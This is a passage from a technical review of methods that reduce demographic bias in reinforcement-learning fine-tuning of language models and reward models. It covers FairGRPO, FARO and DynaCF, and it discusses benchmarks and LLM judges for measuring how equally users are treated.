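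They measured fairness on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how evenly the people were spread over the categories. The test used neutral prompts and prompts with words such as "aggressive" or "professional". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's fairness score rose from 0.521 to 0.677. The match between image and prompt improved slightly, and an aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76. However, the same classifiers supplied both the training reward and the fairness score, and they labelled all three attributes correctly in only 90% of test images. Some of the improvement could therefore come from images they mislabelled.

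Long texts may be harder to balance. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, trained language models to produce a chosen gender mix for each occupation, without a policy gradient. The model first picks a special token that stands for a gender, then writes text to fit it. Training matches the probabilities of these tokens to the target mix. Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from an even split fell from 31 percentage points to 6 for US occupations when the prompt asked for a gender outright, but stayed at 38 points when the prompt asked for a story about someone's working day. DPO made the short answers less balanced. With an even target, the model named the same gender every time for a given occupation, because DPO concentrates on one preferred answer.

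A group-level reward can target real proportions instead of an even split. For example, the original Qwen model made only 8% of software developers women. A model developer could aim for 21%, the actual share in the US, or for 50%. Jiang and colleagues point out that real proportions matter in applications such as medical diagnosis, but that copying them can reinforce existing inequalities.

### Response groups with individual scores

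The "group" in *BiasGRPO* is a response group of four answers to one prompt. A small reward model scores each answer for bias from 0 to 1, independently of the other three, and GRPO then standardises the four scores as usual. A problem about a female nurse gets the same score whether or not all the other problems are about women too. With the squared-error mix reward, its reward would be −0.25 if 12 of 16 answers were about women and +0.25 if only 4 were.

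To train the reward model, the researchers had three large language models pick the most and least biased sentence from sets of four, and converted these choices into scores. They then compared three training methods on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters:

| | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, prompts about demographic groups | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
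| Toxicity, general web prompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO did best on all three bias measures, without any loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its advantage grew with the number of answers per prompt, and with eight answers its accuracy on BBQ rose to 37.8%. The BBQ results are still weak, because guessing among the three options would score about 33%. The reward model's training sentences also came partly from BBQ, so the benchmark is not fully independent of the reward. On a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again reduced toxicity the most, but all three methods lowered accuracy on BBQ, and GRPO lowered it the most, from 48.7% to 47.2%.

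### Equalising accuracy across patient groups

Matched pairs are hard to find in medical imaging, because no older woman's X-ray is identical to a young man's apart from age and sex. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *FairGRPO*, instead try to make a model's diagnoses similarly accurate across patient groups. An answer earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and GRPO standardises these rewards in the usual way. The researchers then divide each standardised reward s by two factors, one for the dataset and one for the patient group within it:

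s_scaled = s / (T_dataset · T_group), where T = √N · r̄

N is the number of samples from that dataset or patient group, and r̄ is their average reward. Small groups and groups with many wrong diagnoses therefore get more weight. A small minimum value prevents division by zero, and a final rescaling over the whole batch keeps updates at a normal size.

Suppose a batch from one dataset has 64 samples from middle-aged patients, with 80% of diagnoses correct, and 4 from patients over 75, with 40% correct. T_group is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 for the middle-aged patients and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the older ones, so each sample from an older patient counts eight times as much as one from a middle-aged patient. The middle-aged patients still have about twice the total influence of the older ones, compared with 16 times under plain GRPO.

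Unlike a penalty on the gap between groups, this rule does not reward the model for becoming less accurate on the groups it diagnoses best. The weights are always positive, so within each response group a correct diagnosis still gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The model could get worse for some patients only as a side effect of learning from others.

The rule would be harder to use for open-ended advice because it compares groups' raw average rewards, which an ordinary reward model's prompt offsets would distort.

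The workshop version of *FairGRPO* reports results across seven clinical datasets, measuring accuracy mainly by F1 score, which is high when a model catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. Compared with GRPO, the spread of F1 scores between demographic groups fell by up to 28.9%, and overall F1 rose by 3.8%.

Dai and colleagues later renamed the method EQPO. On one medical model, QoQ-Med3-8B, they found that it reduced the spread by 43.9%. On another, MedGemma-4B, they report a 27.2% improvement in predictive parity, which requires a positive diagnosis to be equally reliable for every patient group, and a 12.5% rise in F1. But these two figures come from different versions of the method:

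| MedGemma-4B after training with | Predictive parity gap | Spread of F1 | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 22.4 | 0.042 | 0.312 |
| EQPO with patients' age and sex | 11.7 | 0.038 | 0.322 |
| EQPO without them | 25.2 | 0.055 | 0.351 |

The version with demographic labels was fairer than plain GRPO on both measures, with a 3% gain in F1. The 27.2% improvement is relative to a different fairness method. The version without labels had the large gain in F1, but was less fair than plain GRPO on both measures. It groups patients by the rewards their answers earned, and these groups only weakly matched the real demographic groups (0.109 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

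There is some evidence against levelling down. On MedGemma, F1 was higher than under GRPO for 25 of 33 patient groups, including majority groups.

### Equalising average rewards in simulations

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalise gaps between groups directly, though in simulations without a language model. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts λ times the following penalty from the usual PPO objective:

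α |Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + β |V̄₁ − V̄₀|

Ḡ₁ and Ḡ₀ are the average rewards that people with and without the sensitive attribute collected in the last run of the simulation. V̄₁ and V̄₀ are the average future rewards that PPO's second network predicts for the same two groups. So α weights past inequality and β weights expected inequality. The rewards in the first term are already fixed when the optimiser runs, so the formula alone doesn't show which actions to change. An implementation needs another step that turns the gap into a signal for individual actions, as the derivation of expectation matching does for individual answers.

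One simulation models a hospital that receives 300 patients a day, some of whom have impaired mobility and need an escort. Three learning programs choose wards for patients, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of α and β, including zero for both, which is plain PPO. They also tested SOTO, an earlier method that trains each program to balance its own reward against fairness.

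| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The smallest gap was 22% below plain PPO's, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. A milder setting reduced the gap by 3% with almost no drop in patients treated. SOTO had a larger gap, but the hospital treated more than twice as many patients as under plain PPO. The gap doesn't measure whether impaired patients gained anything, so they could well be better off under SOTO even though other patients are further ahead of them.

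### Group parity and pairwise invariance

Fair-PPO's penalty measures demographic parity, which requires average outcomes to be equal across demographic groups. La Malfa and colleagues also define a counterfactual version, which compares the simulation with one where everyone's sensitive attribute is flipped and sums the absolute changes in each individual's expected reward. Because the changes are absolute, one individual's gain cannot cancel another's loss, as it can in a group average.

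The same difference applies to advice. Suppose a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts, and a language model answers two questions from women and men:

| Question | Women's answers | Men's answers |
|---|---|---|
| How to choose a mortgage | 4 | 8 |
| How to negotiate a salary | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

The averages are equal, so a reward for group parity would not change this model. But a woman gets much worse mortgage advice than a man who asks the same question, and a man gets much worse salary advice than a woman. A paired reward would penalize both differences.

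Treating both prompts in every pair alike doesn't guarantee equal group averages either. Suppose a model's pension advice scores 8 for people with an unbroken career and 4 for people who took a career break, whatever their gender. If 60% of the women who ask have taken a break, but only 20% of the men, women's answers average 5.6 and men's average 7.2. No counterfactual pair shows a difference, because changing "woman" to "man" in a prompt leaves the career break in place.

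A developer could close this gap by improving the advice on career breaks, which would help women more often while keeping every pair equal. Giving extra weight to questions the model answers badly, as FairGRPO does, would encourage this improvement. A model penalized for the gap between averages could also close it by giving women better answers than men to the same question, or by giving worse advice on unbroken careers.

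Researchers disagree about how different counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are in theory. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies the causal definition of counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm with parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. Parity depends only on observed outcomes, while counterfactual fairness also depends on what would have happened to the same person if their demographic group had been different. Silva argues that any predictor with parity treats individuals unfairly under some causal explanation of the data.

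Even if Rosenblatt and Witter are right about the causal definition, their result does not apply to edited prompts, which change only the attribute. As in the pension example, a model can pass every paired test while women still get worse advice on average.

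## Would correcting the reward model be enough?

Paired rewards leave the reward model as it is and change how training uses its scores. A developer could instead correct the reward model once and then train with plain GRPO. GRPO uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a corrected reward model would have to satisfy

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r(x′, τ(y₁)) − r(x′, τ(y₂))

for every invariant pair of prompts and every two answers. One answer's lead over another must not depend on the demographic word. The prompt offset cancels on each side, so the two prompts may still have different score levels. Most published methods for fairer reward models impose a weaker condition than this one.

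### Fairness constraints during training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add constraints to the usual Bradley-Terry training. Their method, FARO, needs preference data with a demographic label S for each choice. Let p = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) be the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people actually made. FARO limits how far the average of p may differ between any two demographic groups i and j, in one of three ways:

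- demographic parity: E[p | S = i] ≈ E[p | S = j];
- equalised odds: E[p | S = i, Y = y] ≈ E[p | S = j, Y = y], for y = 0 and y = 1;
- counterfactual fairness: E[p | S = i, U = k] ≈ E[p | S = j, U = k], for every k.

Y is 1 if the reward model ranks the two answers the same way people did, and 0 otherwise. U is an attribute that is allowed to affect the answer. In the paper's example, an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a user's age but not to their gender.

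Because p always refers to the answer people chose, demographic parity here means the reward model predicts every group's choices with the same average confidence. The third condition requires this within each value of U. It compares different people, so despite its name, it is not Kusner and colleagues' causal definition.

The training problem is

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(φ) + Σ λ_c · (gap_c − tolerance_c),

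where φ stands for the reward model's parameters, L is the Bradley-Terry loss, and each λ_c is a price on one constraint. An inner loop trains the reward model at the current prices. An outer loop then raises the price of any gap that exceeds its tolerance and lowers the others, though never below zero. The developer therefore chooses a tolerance, not a penalty strength.

FARO compares each group with one reference group, so nine groups need 8 comparisons instead of 36. It uses probabilities because right-or-wrong verdicts give the optimiser no useful gradient, but two groups can have similar probabilities and very different verdicts. If the reward model assigns 51% to every choice women made and 49% to every choice men made, the probabilities differ by only two points, but the model ranks all the women's pairs correctly and none of the men's.

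A reward model can also meet all three conditions and still increase the difference between answers to the two prompts. In the earlier example, warm answers score two points higher than lists under the woman's prompt and two points lower under the man's. Suppose the women in the preference data always chose warm answers and the men always chose lists. Then p = σ(2) = 0.88 for every choice and all three gaps are zero, but GRPO would still train the model toward warm answers for the woman's prompt and lists for the man's. FARO would not penalize this reward model, because it predicts both groups' choices equally well.

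### From a fair reward to a fair policy

Choi and colleagues also state a theorem about what happens after training. Take a FARO reward model and an unconstrained one trained on the same data, and use each to fine-tune the same starting model with the same KL penalty β. If Δ measures the largest disparity between groups, then

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_plain) + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for imperfect optimisation. The proof uses the formula for the optimal model, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Larger score gaps produce larger probability gaps, and the authors infer that a smaller disparity in the reward produces a smaller disparity in the policy.

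That inference needs a further assumption about the starting model. Suppose everyone prefers good advice to bad, and the starting model gives good advice to 80% of men and 50% of women. An unconstrained reward model happens to give good advice a lead of 1 point for men and 2.4 points for women, while FARO equalises the leads at 1.5. With β = 1, the optimal models give good advice at these rates:

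| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| After the unconstrained reward | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| After the fair reward | 95% | 82% | 13 points |

The unequal reward happens to cancel the starting model's bias, and the fair reward does not. The theorem can hold only if cases like this are excluded, for example by assuming that the starting model treats the groups alike.

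The allowance ε is also less reliable than it looks, because its derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack. The algorithm restarts from random parameters in every outer round and returns the average of all the results, but an average of separately trained networks may not behave like any of them.

A second result limits how much fairness can deteriorate, whatever the reward:

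Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.5. A 500-token answer reaches 0.5 with an average divergence of only 0.001 per token.

For the experiments, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences grouped by sociodemographic attributes. They then had each reward model choose among the options in BBQ. These are the bias scores on ambiguous questions, where zero is ideal:

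| Language model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy on these questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points. In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten sampled answers to each prompt about demographic groups. For Gemma, the chosen answers were 54% to 81% less toxic than answers sampled directly, but for the other two models the reduction was less than 10%.

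Bias fell in all nine BBQ comparisons, but the baseline was the original language model, not an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from the PRISM data. In a separate test on census employment records, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.037 with an unconstrained baseline to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. The researchers did not train a policy on the reward in either language test, so these tests don't show whether fairness carries over through policy-gradient training.

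### Making scores independent of the attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, did train policies on their corrected reward models. Their aim is a reward model whose score would not change if an irrelevant factor Z, such as length or a demographic term, had been different. They have no matched copies of the training texts, so they penalise any statistical dependence on Z:

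L = L_BT + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

Here L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss. The texts are sorted into bins by their value of Z, P_m is the distribution for bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under another, over all functions in a chosen family. The paper describes the penalty as acting on the reward model's internal representation of a text, but its final formula applies the penalty to the reward itself.

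The authors point out that independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Without the ten-point offset, the reward model in the warm-answers example gives scores of 6 and 4 equally often for women and men. The two score distributions match, even though the model ranks the answers in opposite orders for the two groups. A second, "conditional" version of the method matches the score distributions of chosen and rejected answers separately. It would also miss the problem, because the chosen answers all score 6 and the rejected ones all score 4 in both groups.

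For their demographic experiment, the researchers took 35,567 examples from Anthropic's preference data that contained demographic terms and sorted them into 60 bins. They trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization and tested them on DiscrimEval. The table gives the average size of the effects of gender, race and age on the decisions:

| Model | Attribute stated | Attribute implied |
|---|---|---|
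| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 |

When the scenario stated the attribute, ordinary reward training more than doubled the average effect, and both corrected reward models prevented most of the increase. This fits the claim by Demir and colleagues that a biased reward model passes its bias on. But for stated age, the effect was larger with either penalty (0.018) than with the ordinary reward model (0.007), and the conditional penalty increased the effect of implied gender from 0.181 to 0.264. A GPT-4 judge found little change in general answer quality, but nobody compared the advice given to different users.

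The choice between the conditional and unconditional penalties matters, as the work by Veitch and colleagues on causal direction would suggest. In a test with a planted habit of agreeing with the user, the conditional penalty cut the share of prompts with consistently sycophantic answers from 93% to 20%, while the unconditional penalty cut it only to 63%. On film reviews that mentioned music, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, and the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%.

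*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) extends the idea by splitting the representation into two parts. One part predicts preferences, and adversarial training removes any information from the other that would help predict the reward. The paper's invariance tests cover length and sycophancy.

### Measuring how far preferences move

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, come closer to the condition at the start of this section, but for style instead of demographics. They rewrite the chosen answer by fixed rules that change its formatting, length, verbosity or tone, and check how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If m is the original lead and m_k the lead of the k-th rewrite, the sensitivity of a training example is

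s = average of |m − m_k| + μ · (share of rewrites with m_k < 0),

where μ sets the extra penalty for rewrites that reverse the preference. The example then counts in the Bradley-Terry loss with weight max(0.1, 1 − s). If a lead of 1.2 drops to 0.7 when the bullet points are removed, s is 0.5 and the example counts half as much.

The researchers recompute these weights throughout training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a four-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%.

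The same measurement could be adapted to counterfactual prompts by comparing leads across the two arms:

| [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] − [r(x′, τ(y⁺)) − r(x′, τ(y⁻))] |

For warm answers and lists, the measure is |2 − (−2)| = 4, and the preference also reverses. The measure would therefore flag the reward model that FARO and the independence penalty both fail to flag, and prompt offsets would not affect it. Liu and colleagues did not test demographic changes. Lower weights would not enforce equal leads either, since they only reduce the influence of some examples.

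Kumar and colleagues augmented the preference data to target demographics, and report that this reduced the effect of statements such as "I am a woman." Liu and colleagues got slightly worse results when they trained on their rewrites as additional preferences, but their benchmarks measured accuracy, not demographic sensitivity.

### Scoring the reasoning behind a decision

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) train a second reward model to recognise biased reasoning and use it when the language model makes a decision, leaving the language model and its ordinary reward unchanged. The language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness model scores every step from 0 to 1, and chain k gets a vote proportional to exp(r_k / 0.2), where r_k is its average score.

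In one of their examples, a model has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One chain relies on the defendant's criminal record and scores 0.931. Another cites his race as a risk factor and scores 0.699. The first chain's vote therefore counts about 3.2 times as much.

On COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, this method cut the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without loss of accuracy. In comment moderation, gaps related to religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points. When the model inferred people's occupations from short biographies, gender gaps narrowed by more than 20%. The method also worked with Mistral 7B, whose reasoning had not been in the training data. On COMPAS, however, Mistral 7B's gap in true positives was larger with this method than with a simple majority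 vote, though its combined error gap was smaller.

The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased, and its agreement with three of the authors was low (an average kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The three authors agreed more with each other (0.61 on average). GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a step as biased just for naming a group. The fairness model also weights all steps equally, so it gave nearly the same score to a chain that mentioned a racial stereotype but reached its decision on other grounds (0.7443) and one that used race in its decision (0.7450).

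Voting works for a choice between "high risk" and "low risk", but 32 different pieces of savings advice can't be combined by voting. A reward for unbiased reasoning would also have missed that the Black user was never told about the employer's matching contribution, since leaving out a tip doesn't involve stating a stereotype. Hall and colleagues leave the use of their scores in reinforcement learning to future work.

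### What a perfect correction would leave in place

Suppose a reward model did satisfy the equal-lead condition exactly. For the optimal model under a KL penalty, the formula above gives

log( π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) ) = log( π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) + ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β.

The last term is the same in both arms, so it cancels when one arm's equation is subtracted from the other's. The difference in log-odds between the arms is therefore the same as in the starting model. A perfectly corrected reward adds no new tailoring, but it doesn't remove the tailoring already there.

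Suppose the starting model recommends a church workshop to 60% of Black users and 20% of white users, and an employer's matching contribution to the rest. If the corrected reward model scores the two tips equally, training leaves these shares unchanged. If it scores the employer's contribution two points higher and β = 1, the workshop's shares fall to 17% and 3%, and the gap narrows because the workshop becomes rare for both groups.

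Reward Symmetrization has the same limitation, because its averaged score already satisfies the equal-lead condition. It is equivalent to plain GRPO with a reward model corrected by averaging, so its results in the Meta experiment are an indirect test of whether correcting the reward model is enough. A retrained reward model might avoid the demographic commentary that remained in that experiment. If it learned to ignore the user's gender altogether, it could give a low score to "Considerations for women" in an answer about mortgages.

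Transformed Reward Expectation Matching would lose its ability to detect tailoring if it were combined with a corrected reward model. The method detects tailoring when each arm's answers score higher under their own prompt, which a corrected reward model rules out. The two gaps, δ and δ′, would always be equal and opposite. The method could still close a gap in average quality, but it would miss a model that gave women warm answers and men equally good lists. Response Matching, which compares word probabilities, would still penalise that difference.

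### Labels and computing costs

| Method | Extra data needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| FARO | A demographic label for each preference, and sometimes a second attribute | Not given; training repeats in every outer round |
| Independence penalty | A demographic category for each training text | Not given |
| DynaCF | Rule-based rewrites of chosen answers | 12–13% more than ordinary reward-model training |
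| Fairness Reward Model | 255,000 labelled reasoning steps | About 2 hours on four GPUs, then 32 chains per decision |
| Paired rewards | Matched prompts labelled invariant, and for two methods a swap function | About 30 hours on three GPUs per policy run |

The compute requirements aren't directly comparable, because the 30 hours cover training a whole policy, which a developer with a corrected reward model would also have to do. The paired methods based on reward scores add at most a second score per answer, but they add it for every policy, whereas a developer can reuse a corrected reward model.

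FARO and the independence penalty can use ordinary preference data without matched prompts, but they also have no labels for where an attribute matters. Enforcing equal leads on every prompt would be harmful for dependent pairs, such as the requests for female and male filmmakers. Constraints on group averages are loose enough to allow such exceptions, so they also allow unjustified differences. A developer who wants the stricter condition would need the same invariant and dependent labels that a paired reward needs.

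No published experiment appears to compare a retrained reward model with a paired reward, or to combine them. Demir and colleagues cite FARO and the independence penalty but test neither, and they list reward models that ignore irrelevant demographic cues as future work. Choi and colleagues formulate a version of GRPO that adds FARO's penalty to the policy's loss, but report no results for it. A direct test would train four policies on the same prompts, using the original and a corrected reward model, each with and without expectation matching. It should start from an ordinary assistant that already treats users differently, because the equations predict that correcting the reward model alone will fall short in that case.

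## Do better scores show that people are treated more equally?

Anyone who ran that comparison would also have to choose how to measure equal treatment, and that choice could change the result. In the Meta experiment, plain GRPO made the model look less biased on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, while its open-ended answers got worse on all four of the judges' criteria. A developer who had used only BBQ would have concluded that plain GRPO made the model fairer.

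### Multiple-choice tests

BBQ's score for ambiguous questions may partly explain this, because it multiplies a model's error rate by how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype. If 60% of a model's guesses fit the stereotype, the lean is 0.2. A model that guesses on half the questions then has a bias score of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If it learns through training to guess on only a fifth of them, the score falls to 0.04, although its guesses lean as much as before. The Meta models started out small and lightly trained, so they may simply have become better at recognising unanswerable questions. That wouldn't help someone asking about savings, because the model has to give some advice.

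BBQ can still detect some differences between methods. When Demir and colleagues mixed invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts without people in training, bias on the ambiguous questions first fell under every method, then rose again under plain GRPO but stayed lower under both paired rewards. A gap between methods on BBQ may therefore reflect a real difference in how they treat people, but the lack of a gap is weak evidence that there is no difference.

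In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether short benchmarks predict bias in longer, more realistic texts. They call the short benchmarks "trick tests" because researchers designed them to provoke a biased response, not to resemble real use. A 2024 preprint of the paper gives BBQ as an example. Few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or an unnamed boy is better at maths.

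They took three measures of gender bias from the short tests and applied the same formulas to longer texts. One of them, neutrality, is the average distance from an even split over O occupations:

(1/O) Σ | p(male) − p(female) |

In the short test, the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and the two probabilities are the chances that the next word is male or female. In one of the longer tests, the model writes bedtime stories about a child who grows up to be an accountant, and the probabilities are the shares of stories about boys and girls. In the other two, it writes fictional user profiles for product designers and reading exercises for people learning English.

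Results on the short tests did not correlate significantly with results on the longer ones. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was the least biased in longer writing no more often than chance would predict. In the preprint's example of three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model did best on all three short measures but in only two of the nine combinations of measure and writing task, while a random choice would be right in three on average.

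The preprint covers only gender and occupation in seven models that are now old. One of its authors, Chirag Nagpal, also worked on the Meta study, so the two papers are not fully independent. The results also raise a problem for the open-ended half of the Meta evaluation, because bias in one writing task was a poor predictor of bias in another. About half of the Meta study's invariant pairs are health questions, and equal treatment in those answers doesn't guarantee equal treatment in a story or a cover letter.

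### How far the judges agreed

To check the judge models that scored the open-ended answers, Demir and colleagues compared the three judges' ratings of the starting model's answers, on the 0-to-4 scale:

| Pairs and criteria | All three scores identical | All within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant pairs | 81.0% | 85.3% | 0.260 |
| Dependent pairs | 72.4% | 82.5% | 0.386 |
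| Agnostic pairs, invariant criteria | 80.3% | 84.5% | 0.284 |
| Agnostic pairs, dependent criteria | 65.2% | 77.3% | 0.339 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. If they agree on a share p of the answers, and chance alone would produce a share c, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version in the table weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 4 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 4 and 3. By a common convention, values between 0.21 and 0.40 are "fair" agreement.

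Kappa was only 0.260 despite identical scores on 81% of ratings because most of the ratings were close to the maximum. Suppose two judges each give 90 of 100 answers a 4 and the other ten a 2. If each judge picked its ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers. If they actually agree on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. If each judge had instead given half the answers a 4 and half a 2, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreeing on 86 would give a kappa of 0.72.

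So the low figures partly reflect how good the starting model's answers were, as Demir and colleagues point out. But the figures also suggest that the judges often disagree about which answers are bad. In the example, at least one judge marks down 17 answers, which are the ones that matter for detecting bias, but both judges mark down only 3 of them. The real disagreements were also large. On invariant pairs, the judges' scores differed in 19.0% of ratings, and about three quarters of those differences (14.7% of all ratings) were at least two points.

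Demir and colleagues reply that their comparisons average over many answers. With four answers to each prompt in 1,737 pairs, each method's score rests on nearly 14,000 answers, so random errors should largely cancel. Scoring more answers would not remove errors that all three judges share, such as failing to notice that an answer lacks a useful tip. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings, which might have revealed such errors. Demir and colleagues also measured the judges' agreement only on the starting model's answers. Kappa could well be higher on the trained models' answers, whose scores are probably more spread out.

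### Comparing two answers side by side

Each Meta judge had to imagine the other user's answer, but a judge that reads both answers can see what one leaves out. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, generated answers under different user names, and had GPT-4o compare the paired answers. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, so a name is a more realistic cue than a prompt that announces the user's gender.

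The first version of the judge was far too sensitive. When the researchers told it which answer went to which group, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels. They solved this by hiding which group had received each answer. Instead, they asked the judge whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. They showed it every pair in both orders.

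Chance differences could still look like stereotypes. Suppose a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate:

net stereotyping = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

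The result is zero for this model, as it should be.

In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. It was higher in open-ended tasks, and above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups.

They also compared the judge with people, using 50 pairs of answers for gender. The correlation between its ratings and the average human rating was 0.86 for gender, but for race it was 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. For Hispanic and white names, the correlations for other judge models ranged from −0.09 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.69 for the largest Llama 3.1. A judge that works well for gender may therefore be unreliable for race, which accounts for most of the Meta study's counterfactual pairs.

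The Meta judges could see which group each prompt mentioned, and seeing this made GPT-4o over-sensitive. They may be less affected than GPT-4o, since they scored most of the starting model's answers highly. Hiding the group from them would be hard, because many answers name it.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that stereotyping was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it, whereas bias rose in the Meta experiment. The models' starting points may explain much of this difference. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa, and one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. Replacing erratic answers with correct ones leaves less room for stereotypes. The Meta model started from general answers,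 so differences had more room to grow. The two studies also measured different things. A missing savings tip makes one user's advice worse, but a judge looking for harmful stereotypes might not count it.

A second method in the OpenAI study might find such omissions. The judge reads seven pairs of answers at a time and lists recurring differences, such as simpler language for one group. It then checks each difference across thousands of pairs, and the researchers keep the statistically significant ones. For savings advice, this could show that one group is told about employer contributions more often. But the judge was again too sensitive, and its ratings of which answer used simpler language had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings.

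### When one gap closes and another widens

Even a reliable measure may not be the right one to reduce. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) tested whether narrowing one difference between two texts also narrows others. Islam rewrote finished text and did not train a model, so the results are evidence about measurement, not about paired rewards.

The texts were messages about climate change that three language models wrote for particular audiences. Islam compared 660 pairs of messages, one for men and one for women, and made 1,980 contrasts between age groups, keeping the topic, region and stance the same. The age contrasts come from only 330 sets of four messages, so the statistical tests treat each set as one unit.

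The target was the gap in a persuasion index, which a program computes from a message's words:

index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × imperatives

A separate evaluator, Gemma 4 31B, rated how much the two messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, each from 0 (no difference) to 3. It was not told who each message was for. The average of these four ratings is the main outcome. A second evaluator, Olmo 3.1 32B, repeated the ratings.

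Simple word edits cut the average persuasion gap from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age. Rewrites by Qwen2.5-7B also reduced it, whether Islam kept all of them or only those that passed checks on the index and on wording. But the average difference on the four ratings grew in every case:

| Method of closing the persuasion gap | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Olmo | Age, Gemma | Age, Olmo |
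|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | +0.053 | +0.063 | +0.041 | +0.053 |
| All Qwen rewrites | +0.090 | +0.103 | +0.068 | +0.094 |
| Qwen rewrites that passed the checks | +0.033 | +0.046 | +0.027 | +0.038 |

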